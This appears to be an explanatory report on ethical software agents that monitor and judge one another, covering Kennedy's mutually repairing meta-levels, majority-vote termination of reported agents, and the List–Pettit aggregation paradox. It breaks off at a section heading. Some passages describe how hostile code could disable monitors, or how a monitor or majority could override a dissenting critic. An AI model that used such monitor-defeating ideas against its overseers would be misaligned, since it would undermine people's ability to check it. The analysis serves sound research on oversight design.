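# Conflicts between ethical software agents that monitor and judge each other

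## Ethical agents that watch each other, and what counts as a conflict

A software agent is a program that observes its surroundings, decides what to do and acts, without a person directing each step. People use these programs to schedule meetings, monitor patients and fly drones. Much of this work raises moral questions, and researchers in machine ethics, the field that studies how a program could follow moral rules, have designed agents that judge whether an act is right. In a few designs, the agents also judge each other, with no supervisor. Two agents can then reach opposite conclusions about the same act, and no agent in the system has the authority to decide which of them is mistaken.

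### What makes an agent ethical

ETHICAA, a French research project on ethics and autonomous agents, used a broad definition of an artificial agent. *Towards a framework to deal with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2014) defines one as a physical or virtual entity that acts, perceives part of its surroundings, communicates with other agents, and has the autonomy and skills to pursue its goals. Autonomy separates an agent from a merely automatic machine. A washing machine runs the same steps in the same order, while a scouting robot has to adapt to ground its designers never saw. Because each agent perceives only part of its surroundings, two agents in the same building may have seen different things.

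In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted agents by the role ethics plays in how they work. The weakest kind, the ethical impact agent, only has effects that matter morally, as a digital watch does when it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations built into its design, as a cash machine does when it pays out the right sum and limits daily withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent holds general principles and works out what they require in varied situations, so it acts *from* ethics, not merely *according to* it. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness and free will. Moor thought research should aim for explicit ethical agents.

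The line between implicit and explicit agents is not sharp. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, an earlier version of the argument, Moor (2007) allowed that an explicit agent need only act as if it had general principles, and that the difference may sometimes be a matter of degree. The scheme is still used and questioned, and Czyszczoń (2025) reassessed it against the European Union's AI Act.

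A records program that never releases a file to anyone outside the staff is an implicit agent. A program is an explicit agent if it stores "protect the resident's privacy" and "keep families informed" and works out which of the two governs a given request. An explicit agent can produce a *verdict*, a judgement that an act, or another agent's judgement, is right or wrong. In this report, an "ethical agent" is an explicit software agent, one that represents moral rules or values and uses them to choose its own acts or to judge the acts of others. Words like "judge" and "believe" do not imply that the agent has an inner life. Moor borrows here from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who holds that treating a complex system as if it had beliefs and goals is often the best way to predict what it will do.

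In *Metacognitive Agents for Ethical Decision Support* (2022), the computer scientist Catriona Kennedy describes how one might build such an agent. The agent's knowledge base holds broad values, such as fairness and honesty, and norms, which are specific interpretations of those values. More generally, a norm is a rule that makes an act obligatory, permitted or forbidden under stated conditions. Two agents can share every value and still hold different norms, because fairness, for example, can mean equal access to resources or equal opportunities. Each option comes with arguments for and against, and the agent checks the option against its norms and explains any violation.

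### Supervisors above, or monitors side by side

An agent that judges other agents has to examine how they reason as well as what they do. The usual word for this is reflection. In *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 36 software architectures that keep records of their own processing and found no shared terminology. In *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis and Sarkadi (2023) doubt that a single precise definition is possible. Their account centers on a process that detects what an agent is considering, sets it in a wider context and can stop the act. They point to Amazon's recruiting tool, which discriminated by gender and had no mechanism for checking its own output against social norms.

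*Reflective hybrid intelligence* distinguishes two senses of "reflection". In computing, it is a system's capacity to monitor and improve its own behaviour, while in ethics its aim is a well-argued choice among possible acts. The agents in this report need both, so *reflection* here means examining an agent's own reasoning or another's, with the power to act on the result.

The *object-level* is the part of a system that perceives, reasons about and acts on the outside world. The *meta-level* monitors, evaluates and can correct the reasoning of another part. *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) illustrates the difference with toy blocks. The object-level predicts that putting the red block on the blue one will cover the top of the blue block, while the meta-level predicts that the system's understanding of "blocks" and "surfaces" is limited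 and that it may get confused.

In the standard arrangement, a meta-level monitors and controls the object-level below it. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) traces this picture to the psychologists Nelson and Narens, who in 1990 described monitoring as information flowing upward and control as decisions flowing downward. The meta-level keeps a model of the object-level, but the object-level has no model of the meta-level. In a hierarchy of supervisors, each level watches the one below, and when two levels disagree, the higher one decides. The weakness is that nothing watches the top level, and adding another level above it leaves the new one unwatched.

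Agents in a mutual network are *mutually reflective*, meaning that each monitors and evaluates the reasoning or conduct of the others, so that all are watched and none is on top. "Meta-level" then describes a role rather than a fixed position. When agent A examines B's reasoning, A is the meta-level and B the object-level, but B may be examining A at the same time. Kennedy and Sloman proposed such a design in *Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection* to let a program survive attacks on its own monitoring parts. In the 2022 paper, Kennedy uses the phrase "distributed and mutual metacognition" and notes that it is possible among several agents as well as within one.

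When agents oversee their peers, the oversight may have no clear limit. *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance* (2026), a paper on generative AI, accepts that regulation may extend across models, tools, users and organisations, and relies on a higher-order process to limit it. In a network of equals, that process would have to belong to one agent or to all of them jointly, and those agents may be the ones in dispute.

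### One log entry, two verdicts

A care home might have two ethical agents, A and B, that each judge the conduct recorded in the home's log and check each other's judgements. According to one entry, a resident's daughter asked to see her mother's medical record and the front desk withheld it. A judges that withholding the record was right, while B judges that it was wrong.

Agents A and B may disagree about the *facts*. For example, A may have a form in which the mother refused consent, while B has an older copy of the file without that form. *A roadmap towards ethical autonomous agents* (Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues, 2015), the ETHICAA project's longer study, calls this a knowledge conflict and gives an example from aviation. Two agents share control of an aircraft's altitude and both want to fly at 5,000 feet. One estimates the current altitude at 6,000 feet and the other at 4,000, so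 one descends and the other climbs. An accurate altimeter reading would resolve the conflict.

A and B may agree on what happened but disagree about why. The log contains no reason for the refusal. A infers that the desk was guarding the mother's privacy, while B infers that it was hiding a medication error. Motive matters under many norms, so the explanation changes the verdict. Better evidence also helps here, but less reliably, because the same records can fit two different motives.

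Even if A and B agree on the facts and on the motive, which was privacy, they can still differ over *which norm applies, or which weighs more*. A may rank the mother's privacy above the family's interest in her care, while B ranks them the other way. Or both may accept that records are confidential except to relatives who share in the care, but disagree about whether weekly visits count as sharing in it. *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and Getir Yaman, 2025) names similar choices that autonomous agents already face, such as safety over a person's autonomy or accuracy over fairness. In the aircraft example, the counterpart is what Boissier and colleagues call a logical conflict. Both agents read 4,000 feet, but one's goal is to climb to 6,000 and the other's is to descend to 2,000, so a better altimeter would not resolve the conflict.

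The last source is *authority*, or who was entitled to decide. A may hold that desk staff can refuse such a request on their own. B may hold that only the mother or her physician can, which makes the refusal wrong even if the physician would have refused too. Competence does not settle who is entitled to decide. Moor observes that a woman could justifiably prefer to choose her next meal herself even if a robot were perfectly competent to choose it. Boissier and colleagues raise the same difficulty about electronic health cards. Any physician should be able to read one in an emergency, but somebody has to define "emergency".

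Sharing everything the agents can observe removes at most the first two sources. A and B could have identical files and a full account of the desk's motives and still disagree. Suppose each assigns a weight *p* to privacy and a weight *f* to the family's need to know, and approves of withholding when *p* is greater than *f*. If A's weights are *p* = 3 and *f* = 2, and B's are *p* = 2 and *f* = 3, A judges withholding right and B judges it wrong. Neither has misread the log or made an arithmetic error, and no further log entry could contain the correct weights. The same is true of authority, since a staff register can show who held which post but not whether the holder ought to prevail over the resident.

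New facts can still end some disputes that look moral. If the daughter turned out to need the record to stop a dangerous combination of drugs, both agents might well favour releasing it, because *f* would rise above *p* for each of them. But nothing guarantees that the two sets of norms will lead to the same judgement once the new facts are known. Citing the law does not settle the matter either. Both agents can look up what the law requires, but as Boissier and colleagues remark, an unethical law is still a law, so an agent can accept that the refusal was legal and still judge it wrong.

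Belloni and colleagues go further, holding that none of the many ethical frameworks is better than the others and that ethical conflicts have no "good" solution. Many philosophers would reject that, but the difficulty does not depend on it. Even if exactly one of the two agents is right about the record, their shared log cannot be used to determine which.

### Conflicts inside an agent and conflicts between agents

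Here, an *ethical conflict* is a situation in which agents reach incompatible verdicts on the same act or require incompatible acts. Boissier and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a situation that involves several agents and may deprive at least one human being of privacy or dignity. The care-home case fits both definitions. Both verdicts could stand if nothing depended on them, but the next time the daughter asks for the record, she will either receive it or not.

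This is different from a *moral dilemma*, a situation in which at least one applicable obligation must be broken. A dilemma can arise for a single agent. If A alone has a duty to protect the record and a duty to inform the daughter, it must break one of them. A will still produce an answer, because its decision rule returns one. Boissier and colleagues call such cases false dilemmas because the agent always decides by some model and some criterion. The true dilemma concerns what lies beyond the model, such as how to quantify a loss of dignity. Moor is describing conflict within a single agent when he writes that explicit ethical agents can work out reasonable resolutions where principles conflict.

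Two agents can be in conflict without either facing a dilemma. Agent A might have only a privacy rule and agent B only a rule about informing families, so each would reach its verdict without weighing competing duties. Conversely, two agents facing the same dilemma may agree on which duty to break. Unlike a single agent, a pair of agents has no one decision rule that covers the whole dispute. Kennedy's 2008 design shows that this kind of conflict can also arise within one machine, since its monitors belong to a single agent and can still give competing explanations of the same failure.

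### Dissent as evidence of a fault

In a mutual network, A's task includes finding errors in B. When B says A's verdict is wrong, A can treat the objection as a reason to reconsider or as a sign that B is malfunctioning. B can do the same with A's reply. Kennedy describes this symmetry for software faults, where one monitor reports that the other has misdiagnosed an error, and the other may report an error in the first.

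An ordinary malfunction can often be checked against a reference, such as a record of how the component behaves when it works. Moral dissent is harder to classify, because B may be working as its designers intended. How suspicious A should be depends on how often it expects a sound agent to disagree. Suppose A starts from a 1 per cent chance that B is faulty, and a faulty B would object to this verdict half the time. If sound agents object in 10 per cent of such cases, B's objection raises the chance of a fault to only about 5 per cent. If A assumes that sound agents object once in a thousand cases, the same objection raises it to about 83 per cent. An agent whose designers left no room for reasonable disagreement will therefore treat nearly all dissent as a sign of a fault. An agent that overestimates how often sound agents disagree will mistake one corrupted by an attacker for one with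 different values.

Making the two agents alike would remove most of their disagreement, but also most of the reason for having two. Kennedy notes that a monitor needs a different model from that of the agent it checks, or it has no grounds for questioning that agent.

A third agent, C, would not be neutral. It has its own norms, it watches A and B while they watch it, and whichever of them it rules against can report it as faulty. A majority vote among the three has the same problem. The network could instead hand the dispute to an *arbiter*, meaning a person, agent or procedure whose decision ends a conflict whether or not the parties agree. But an arbiter that nobody checks brings back the problem of a hierarchy with an unmonitored member at the top.

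The first five of the eight cases below are designs, each with its own way of ending a disagreement: monitors that repair each other, a vote among three agents, ETHICAA's agents that judge one another, an advisor called Jiminy that settles disputes by argument, and bargaining. The other three show how disagreements unfold when the agents are language models and their norms are not written out as rules. In one, models debate everyday moral disputes; in another, a group of a hundred divides over cheating; and in the third, models pursue incompatible tasks on one computer system.

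## Kennedy's mutually monitoring meta-levels

Catriona Kennedy's work on mutual monitoring began in computer security. A program that must survive without human help, such as the controller of a distant vehicle, needs a part that detects and repairs faults, and an intelligent attacker will target that part first. In the early 2000s Kennedy and Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, built a program whose monitors protected each other. In 2008 Kennedy examined what happens when such monitors disagree. Their disagreements are about software faults rather than morals, but the monitors are equals that can rewrite each other, and Kennedy worked out in some detail how a dispute between them would unfold and what might end it.

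### The regress of supervisors

Suppose a program has an object-level, O1, that steers the vehicle, and a meta-level, M1, that checks O1's reasoning. An intruder who alters M1's failure-detection code can make M1 accept everything as normal. M1 is unlikely to detect the change, since it would have to use the damaged code to do so. Even without sabotage, M1 relies on a model of how O1 normally works, just as O1 relies on a model of the world, and M1's model may be wrong or incomplete. Kennedy argues that questioning that model takes a further meta-level, which relies on a model of its own, and so on without end. This is a form of the homunculus problem, named after the idea that people see because a little man in the head looks at the pictures, which would require a smaller man in his own head. In *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Sloman (2008) accepts that there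 can in principle be any number of layers of controllers, each controlling the one below, but expects practical limits.

Kennedy closes the chain of monitors by having two meta-levels, M1 and M2, monitor both O1 and each other, reading traces and modifying code where necessary. Every meta-level is then another meta-level's object-level, which is what Kennedy means by a closed network. The number of components stays finite, and each is monitored by at least one other. Some gaps will remain in practice, but Kennedy requires only that the network cover whatever the agent needs to survive.

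The monitors run continuously and in parallel. If O1, M1 and M2 took turns instead, a fault in O1 could stop it from handing over control, and the monitors would never run. In most applications, however, the monitors have to coordinate their interventions and carry them out in sequence, because a vehicle, for example, cannot turn left and right at once. M1 and M2 can therefore hold opposite diagnoses indefinitely, and this becomes a problem only when both try to intervene.

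Every monitor in a closed network is watched, but none has final authority, so M1's approval of M2 is only as reliable as M1. The arrangement still improves security because, as Sloman puts it, an intruder has to disable all the monitors simultaneously to escape detection. How hard that is depends on how independently they fail. If each of two monitors has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month, and the failures are unrelated, both fail in the same month once in 10,000 months. If the same flaw causes both failures, they fail together once in 100 months. Kennedy also recommends re-using the same rules and code in different monitoring roles, so that the system stays simple enough to learn its own behaviour. This is in tension with keeping failures independent, because a flaw in shared code affects every monitor that uses it.

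### The Treasure experiments

Kennedy tested the idea in a small virtual world called Treasure. A vehicle collects treasure, avoids ditches and has to recharge before its energy runs out. Stored treasure slowly loses value, and if the total falls below a minimum, the system "dies". Kennedy injected faults to imitate breakdowns and sabotage. Some affected the vehicle's perception, so that it did not notice a nearby ditch. Others affected the components meant to detect and repair such failures.

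The program consisted of condition–action rules, such as "if a ditch is ahead, turn", grouped into modules for sensing, reasoning, acting and monitoring. Nolte and colleagues describe a system that kept a trace of every rule fired, along with the check of whether the rule could apply, and detected an anomaly when an expected event failed to occur. For example, if the rule for registering a ditch normally fires on the approach to one, its absence from the trace is a warning. According to Kennedy, an anomaly counted as a failure only if the vehicle's situation also worsened unexpectedly, so an unfamiliar pattern of reasoning that did no harm would not trigger a repair. When both signs were present, the monitor replaced the suspect component with a trusted backup.

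All this requires the monitors to know what normal looks like. They learned it by a method from Kennedy and Sloman's *Acquiring a self model to enable autonomous recovery from faults* (2002). O1's normal behaviour is easy to record, because O1 can simply drive around while the monitors watch. A monitor's normal behaviour is harder to record. What matters is how it reasons when something breaks, and in a safe world nothing breaks. Kennedy therefore needed more than one phase of training:

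1. In a protected environment, M1 and M2 each build a model of O1's traces.
2. The environment now permits attacks, but only on O1. M1 detects and repairs the damage while M2 records how M1 reasons as it does so. Then they swap.
3. Attacks can hit anything, including the monitors. M2 uses its record of M1 at work to recognise when M1 has stopped working properly, and repairs it. M1 can do the same for M2.

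The step from phase 2 to phase 3 assumes that M1's handling of a faulty monitor looks much like its repair of O1, which is all M2 has seen M1 do. Kennedy thinks this is reasonable as long as M1 uses the same code for both. If the two looked very different, M2 could mistake M1's first criticism of a fellow monitor for a breakdown in M1.

Kennedy and Sloman report that the system recovered from certain kinds of hostile code that caused wrong decisions in the virtual world, even when the attack had also disabled some of its self-monitoring components. The system they built was simpler than the full design. It had two agents with identical object-levels, and each agent's monitor could modify the other's monitor but could not directly reach the other's object-level. The system also matched patterns in the traces without interpreting them.

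Kennedy's doctoral thesis extended the scheme to three meta-levels, each monitoring the other two, with a majority vote to coordinate interventions. Training had to include votes, because a monitor that has never observed one has no model of a normal vote. This worked in the restricted test world, but Kennedy still considers it a significant challenge for large real systems, partly because the monitors would have to learn about each other in parallel rather than in turn.

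### A disagreement about steps S and U

Kennedy's 2008 paper considers monitors that must explain a failure before they can plan a repair, which is harder than replacing a broken part with a backup. She reasons through her examples and did not run them as experiments. In the easiest example, M2 finds that M1 overlooked an error in O1. M1 has reported nothing, so the two do not disagree. In Example 2.2, M1 has reported an error in O1 at step S, and M2 reports that M1 is wrong and the error is in step U. Because M1 also monitors M2, it may then report an error in M2.

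Suppose the vehicle has driven into a ditch, S is the step that interprets the sensor readings, and U is the step that picks a route. M1 finds the trace of S unusual and is set to replace S. M2 finds S sound and is set to replace U. Kennedy compares this to the inner speech of one person who suspects a mistake at S but keeps open the possibility that S was fine, that U was wrong, and that the suspicion itself is the error. The word "I" in that speech refers to M1 as the one that suspects, O1 as the one that made the mistake, and M2 as the one that keeps an open mind.

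A person in this state is merely undecided. The problem is worse for two monitors that can modify each other, because each one's diagnosis gives it grounds to repair the other. Whichever monitor acts first removes the other's objection to the repair.

M2 can criticise M1 only if it works from a different model. Kennedy suggests that M1 could study which rules fired, while M2 compares snapshots of O1's and M1's short-term memory to see how the contents changed. M1's model would then cover why the vehicle chose an action, and M2's would cover how its beliefs and goals changed along the way. A fault might show up in the memory contents even when the rule firings look normal.

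A rough calculation shows how independence between the monitors reduces undetected errors but creates conflicts. Assume that the fault is always in S or U and that each monitor names the right step nine times in ten. If M1 and M2 work identically, they always agree, and in 10 cases out of 100 they are both wrong with no disagreement to reveal the error. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong in only 1 case, but they contradict each other in 18. M1 is right in nine of those and M2 in the other nine, so the disagreement doesn't show which of them to believe.

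### What could end the dispute

In Kennedy's simplest remedy, the first meta-level to decide how to act broadcasts its decision, which inhibits all the others. They cannot evaluate the winner's action until it has made some progress, so the system should not switch rapidly back and forth between repairs. She grants that slower oscillation may still occur, and remarks that people facing complex problems also have false starts. The rule makes sense when two monitors have found two different faults and only need to take turns. In Example 2.2 it selects the faster diagnosis, but speed is no evidence that a diagnosis is correct, and a corrupted monitor that skips the analysis will usually be the fastest.

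Another danger is deadlock, in which two processes each wait for something the other holds. Deadlock requires four conditions, one of which is that no process can take a resource away from another. Kennedy points out that a meta-level can interrupt another that is holding a resource for too long, for example because it is making no progress, so that condition fails. This prevents deadlock, but M1 and M2 may still keep interrupting each other in turn for a long time without either changing its diagnosis.

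A monitor that contains hostile code can do rapid damage, so Kennedy uses a standard technique from fault-tolerant computing, a majority vote on whether a component may act. Two monitors that disagree would tie, so the vote requires a third. A hostile monitor then cannot act alone, provided that the other two are sound. The vote helps less in Example 2.2. If M3 reads rule traces the way M1 does, it will tend to repeat M1's mistakes, and M2 will be outvoted in cases where it is right. Kennedy also notes that getting distributed components to agree is itself a hard problem, though researchers have made significant progress on it.

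Her most ambitious remedy is a single global explanation. One meta-level, the narrator, collects the belief states of all the others and links them into a coherent account of what the system is doing and why. Several meta-levels may contribute to the account, a sentence at a time. To keep the network closed, the others must also be able to monitor the narrator, doubt it and interrupt it. Kennedy expects no oscillation, because interruptions come only after some delay. The narrator could be a temporary coalition of components rather than a fixed component.

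This idea is attractive for coordination, since a monitor that knows the other's hypothesis can at least avoid working against it. It is harder to use it to end the dispute in Example 2.2. If the account records both hypotheses, the dispute remains. If it includes only one, the narrator has acted as an arbiter, and M1 and M2 may then challenge the narrator, as a closed network requires. The regress therefore continues in another form, as a series of challenges over time. The delay limits how often these challenges occur but not how many there are.

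Kennedy acknowledges several drawbacks. Monitoring, communication and coordination all take computing time. Wrong interventions can harm the task, for instance by making the object-level learn something irrelevant. Every mechanism for coordinating the monitors also makes them more complicated and therefore harder to monitor. Because connecting everything to everything would be inefficient, she proposes that the system disable a connection when enough meta-levels agree that it has been unproductive or harmful to the task. This is sensible for software faults, but it would also let a majority cut off a critic whose objections it considers a nuisance.

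### Philosophical agents

At about the same time, Rose and Huhns (2001), two computer scientists at the University of South Carolina, hoped to prevent such conflicts by giving all the agents the same principles. In *Philosophical Agents*, they had in mind distant NASA missions, where noisy or narrow communication channels would force software agents to decide locally. They hoped these decisions would still be "coherent globally", and thought people could trust the agents if the agents adopted explicit ethical principles that people understood and agreed with. They adapted seven principles from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In order of priority, an agent must not harm the mission, by action or inaction; must not harm the mission's participants; must not harm itself; must make rational progress toward the mission's goals; must follow established conventions; must make rational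 progress toward its own goals; and must operate efficiently.

The ranking of the seven principles settles some conflicts in advance. For example, an agent cannot defend damaging another agent on grounds of efficiency. But the ranking does not determine how a principle applies to a case. Rose and Huhns mention an agent that shuts down a probe's communications link for diagnostics, cutting the other agents off from ground control. One observer could hold that the shutdown harms the mission, and another that leaving a suspect link untested harms it. Both would be appealing to the first principle, so the ranking cannot decide between them. Rose and Huhns also argue that deadlock would disappear if every agent obeyed the principles, because being stuck violates the duty to make progress. This seems to confuse forbidding deadlock with preventing it, since two agents can both be trying to make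 progress and still block each other.

Rose and Huhns acknowledge some of these limits. They write that agents can stretch any universal principle, that everyday duties such as keeping promises have no ranking among themselves, and that the ethical theories they draw on are all designed for a single agent. They leave an explicitly multiagent ethics for further study. Their design also relies on the agents thinking differently. In reply to the worry that agents with one philosophy would all fail at once, they say that different experiences will give the agents different perspectives, as happens with identical twins, and that the agents will therefore act differently. Kennedy wanted the same independence, and it brings the same disagreements here.

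A year later, Rose, Huhns and colleagues (2002) tested the proposal in simulation in *An Agent Architecture for Long-Term Robustness*. Their 24 agents had 100 time steps to gather 50 mineral samples on a grid of 60 by 45 squares. Some agents were faulty or malicious and announced false locations for clusters of samples. The researchers tried agents that trusted every report until they caught the sender in an error, and skeptical agents that trusted nobody until their own observations had confirmed a report. With three clusters on the grid, agents that detected and ignored bad sources did better than both agents that believed everything and agents that did not cooperate.

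The researchers argued that ignoring an offender was often not enough, because the first principle also forbids harm through inaction. An agent that concludes another is faulty must therefore stop it. But a bad agent could use the same power against good ones. So Rose and colleagues had agents report offenders to a coordinating agent, which terminated any agent that enough others had reported. They tried thresholds of one, two and three reports, and three worked best. The faulty agents then collected far fewer samples, and the sound agents in the skeptical group did slightly better than before.

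Because the agents in this experiment share the first principle, two agents that each believe the other is harming the mission are each required to have the other stopped. The threshold of three protects against a lone accuser, but not against three agents that share a mistake, and no agent has the power to restrain the coordinator. The scheme worked as well as it did because the accusations were about minerals, which an agent could check by going to the announced spot and looking.

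### When the dispute is over right and wrong

The monitors in Treasure had a learned record of normal reasoning to compare with, a measure of whether things were getting worse, and a backup known to be good. None of these helps in the same way with agents A and B in the care home, who reached opposite verdicts on the withheld medical record.

When B judges that withholding the record was wrong, its trace may look normal, with every expected rule firing in order, even if B's norms are bad. Conversely, if B meets a new type of case and rightly revises its view, the trace will be unusual, and A may classify the revision as a fault. The learned model measures whether an agent is behaving as it did in training, which bears on right and wrong only if the agent's verdicts in training were right.

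In Treasure, the second sign of failure was an unexpected worsening of the vehicle's situation. Both monitors could read the value of the treasure and had no reason to disagree about what counted as a loss. In the care home, A counts a breach of the mother's privacy as a worsening, and B counts the daughter's ignorance as one. Any score that combined the two would need the weights that A and B disagree about.

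Repair, which Sloman describes as restoring the original code to the defective module, fails too. If B's original code contains the norms that A objects to, restoring it changes nothing, and the dispute returns with the next request. If A installs its own norms in B, the dispute ends, but A loses its critic because B now has the same norms. The dispute over S and U is easier to settle, because someone could replace S, run the vehicle again and see whether it still drives into the ditch. Releasing the record next time would not show whether A or B was right.

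Kennedy's writing on ethical agents includes a 2000 paper on agents with human concerns, presented at a convention of the AISB (a British society for AI research), and the 2004 chapter *Agents for Trustworthy Ethical Assistance*. Her 2022 paper on decision support deals with people and organisations that fail to act on values they already hold. In one example, a manager under pressure plans redundancies and forgets about the employees who are not in the room. Kennedy proposes simulating such a biased decision-maker, and then an adviser agent that sees the same situation and has learned to correct the same bias in itself. The adviser can explain that it too first preferred option A, then realised this was impulsive, and now proposes option B. It can also point out that none of the other agent's arguments mentioned an ethical norm.

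The adviser compares actual reasoning with a *required* decision process, which designers specify from ethical norms, whereas the monitors in Treasure compared it with a record of past behaviour. This gives the adviser a basis for calling a decision wrong and not merely unusual. Unlike M1 and M2, the adviser and the biased agent are not equals, because the design assumes that the biased agent's self-monitoring is absent or ineffective and that the adviser has the norms right. The paper is a research roadmap and leaves open how well such an adviser would work.

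One of its rules would cause difficulty in the care home. Kennedy suggests that if an argument shows that an option violates an ethical norm, the agent should exclude the option without weighing the other arguments. Releasing the record violates the norm of privacy, and withholding it violates the norm of keeping families informed. An agent that held both norms without exceptions would have to exclude both options. An agent that held only one would exclude the option the other agent recommends.

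Better records of reasoning would help with part of this. Nolte and colleagues list two later designs by Kennedy, from 2012 and 2021, that record logical arguments as justifications for decisions. With such a log, A could see that B never considered the mother's refusal of consent, or that B had decided a similar case the other way last week. B might accept that these are errors by its own standards. But A could not learn from the log whether B gives privacy too little weight.

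Kennedy says the norms should come from outside the network, through a democratic and participatory process among people. A longer-term aim is for people and agents to refine the norms together by learning from each other. She adds that this requires agreement on what kinds of refinement to allow, and under what conditions.

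## Three agents vote on one act

Kennedy's three meta-levels voted on whether a component could act, so that one hostile monitor could not act alone. The care home could do the same by adding a third agent, C, having all three judge the front desk's refusal to release the record, and adopting the verdict that at least two of them share. Majority voting is one form of *aggregation*, a rule that turns several agents' verdicts into one collective verdict. With three voters and a yes-or-no question, a tie is impossible. But the agents can disagree about the reasons behind their verdicts, and the majority verdict can then contradict the majority's views on those reasons.

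### Majorities that contradict each other

Suppose this time the agents agree on the norm. All three hold that withholding the record was wrong if and only if two claims are true: the daughter was entitled to the record (*p*), and disclosing it would have caused no harm (*q*). A accepts both claims. B accepts that the daughter was entitled to the record but believes disclosure would have harmed the mother, who had kept a diagnosis from her family. C sees no harm in disclosure but denies that the daughter was entitled to the record, because the mother never signed a consent form.

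| | *p*: daughter entitled? | *q*: disclosure harmless? | Withholding wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent has applied the shared norm correctly, yet a majority accepts *p*, a majority accepts *q*, and a majority rejects the verdict that follows from them. A and B accept *p*, and A and C accept *q*, but only A accepts both and therefore the verdict.

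List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating sets of judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. A court finds a defendant liable for breach of contract if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges can split over those two points as A, B and C do. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim wins two votes to one, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice.

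### The List–Pettit theorem

Majority voting is not the only rule with this problem. List and Pettit proved that no aggregation rule can meet a short list of requirements when the agents have to judge two separate claims, the combined claim that both are true, and its denial. Three of the requirements concern how the rule treats agents and claims:

- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of judgements the agents might hold, as long as each agent's own judgements are rational.
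- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the agents swap judgements with each other, so no agent counts for more than another.
- *Systematicity*: the collective judgement on a claim depends only on the agents' judgements on that claim, and in the same way for every claim. If two votes are enough for *p*, two votes are enough for anything else.

The remaining requirements define "rational". A set of judgements is complete if it includes each claim or its denial, consistent if it never includes both, and deductively closed if it includes everything that follows from the claims in it. The theorem assumes that each agent meets these standards and requires the group to meet them too.

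Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of votes for a claim matters. In the table, three claims have two votes each: *p*, *q*, and "not both *p* and *q*". The group must therefore accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, "both *p* and *q*" follows from the first two and contradicts the third. If it accepts none, completeness forces it to accept "both *p* and *q*", which implies *p*, a claim it did not accept. The impossibility thus remains even though adding C removed the ties. With only two agents, a tie makes the proof shorter. If A accepts "both *p* and *q*" and B denies it, the claim and its denial have one vote each, so the group must accept both, which is a contradiction, or neither, which violates completeness.

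The result resembles Kenneth Arrow's theorem on combining people's rankings of several options. According to List and Pettit's companion paper, *Aggregating sets of judgments: two impossibility results compared*, the two theorems are related, but neither follows trivially from the other.

### Ways out and what they cost

A network can still reach a verdict if it gives up one of the requirements. It could vote on *p* and *q* and derive the verdict from the results, which abandons systematicity. The network then judges that withholding the record was wrong, although B and C both judge that it was not. The collective position is coherent, and the home can explain it to the daughter. But the agents must first agree on which claims are the reasons, and List and Pettit see no independent way to identify them. B might be more confident that the desk acted properly than it is of any claim about entitlement,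 and work out its view on entitlement from that verdict.

Whoever decides how finely to divide the reasons can also decide the verdict. For example, entitlement could itself depend on two conditions, that the mother had consented and that the daughter had proved her identity. If A accepted both, B only the consent and C only the proof of identity, a vote on entitlement would fail by two to one, but separate votes on the two conditions would both pass.

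Voting on the verdict alone gives the opposite result: withholding was not wrong. This respects the views of B and C, but the network can't justify the result, because B relies on harm, C relies on lack of entitlement, and a majority rejects each of these reasons. That is a serious defect in agents whose job includes examining each other's reasoning. Voting this way can also contradict earlier votes on the same reasons. List and Pettit describe a political party that votes in January to cut taxes, votes in June to spend more on defence, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. Likewise, if the agents had already ruled in separate cases that this daughter was entitled to the record and that disclosing it was harmless, a vote that clears the desk would contradict those rulings.

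A network could instead abandon anonymity and give some agents authority. If the group always adopts A's judgements, the paradox disappears and A is a supervisor. List and Pettit also consider a milder arrangement, in which one member decides only when a paradox arises and the others can appeal. Among equals, the appeal would go back to the agents whose votes produced the paradox.

Dividing the authority by subject can produce a verdict that every expert rejects, though it looks fairer. Suppose B knows the rules on access and decides *p*, while C knows medicine and decides *q*. In the table, B accepts *p* and C accepts *q*, so the network must conclude that withholding was wrong, though both judge that it was not. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, prove that, under plausible conditions, giving such rights to two or more members is incompatible with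 the principle that a group accepts whatever its members unanimously accept. For example, if A accepted only *p*, as B does, all three agents would judge that withholding was not wrong, but the rulings of B and C would still commit the network to calling it wrong. The conflict disappears if the judgements or the rights meet special conditions, but a designer cannot count on that when the agents are free to disagree. Some would also reject the allocation of rights, since the care-home dispute arose partly over who was entitled to decide.

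A stricter majority rule gives up completeness. List showed that if the agents vote on *k* claims, counting a claim and its denial as one, the results are always consistent when acceptance requires more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes. Here *k* is three, so a claim needs more than two thirds of the votes, which in a group of three means all of them. No claim in the table reaches that threshold, so the network accepts neither the claims nor their denials. The record stays behind the desk, so in practice the lack of a verdict favours the refusal.

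Majority voting also works if the agents can be placed in a row so that, for every claim, those who accept it stand on one side and those who reject it on the other. The majority then always agrees with the agent in the middle, and that agent is consistent. A, B and C cannot form such a row because C is alone in rejecting *p*, B is alone in rejecting *q*, and A is alone on the verdict, so whichever of them stood in the middle would be outvoted on something. Discussion might bring their views into line, but nobody can guarantee in advance how it will end, which is why the theorem includes its first condition. The Jiminy advisor, a later design, settles disputes by weighing arguments instead of counting votes.

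### Condorcet's theorem and the value of a majority

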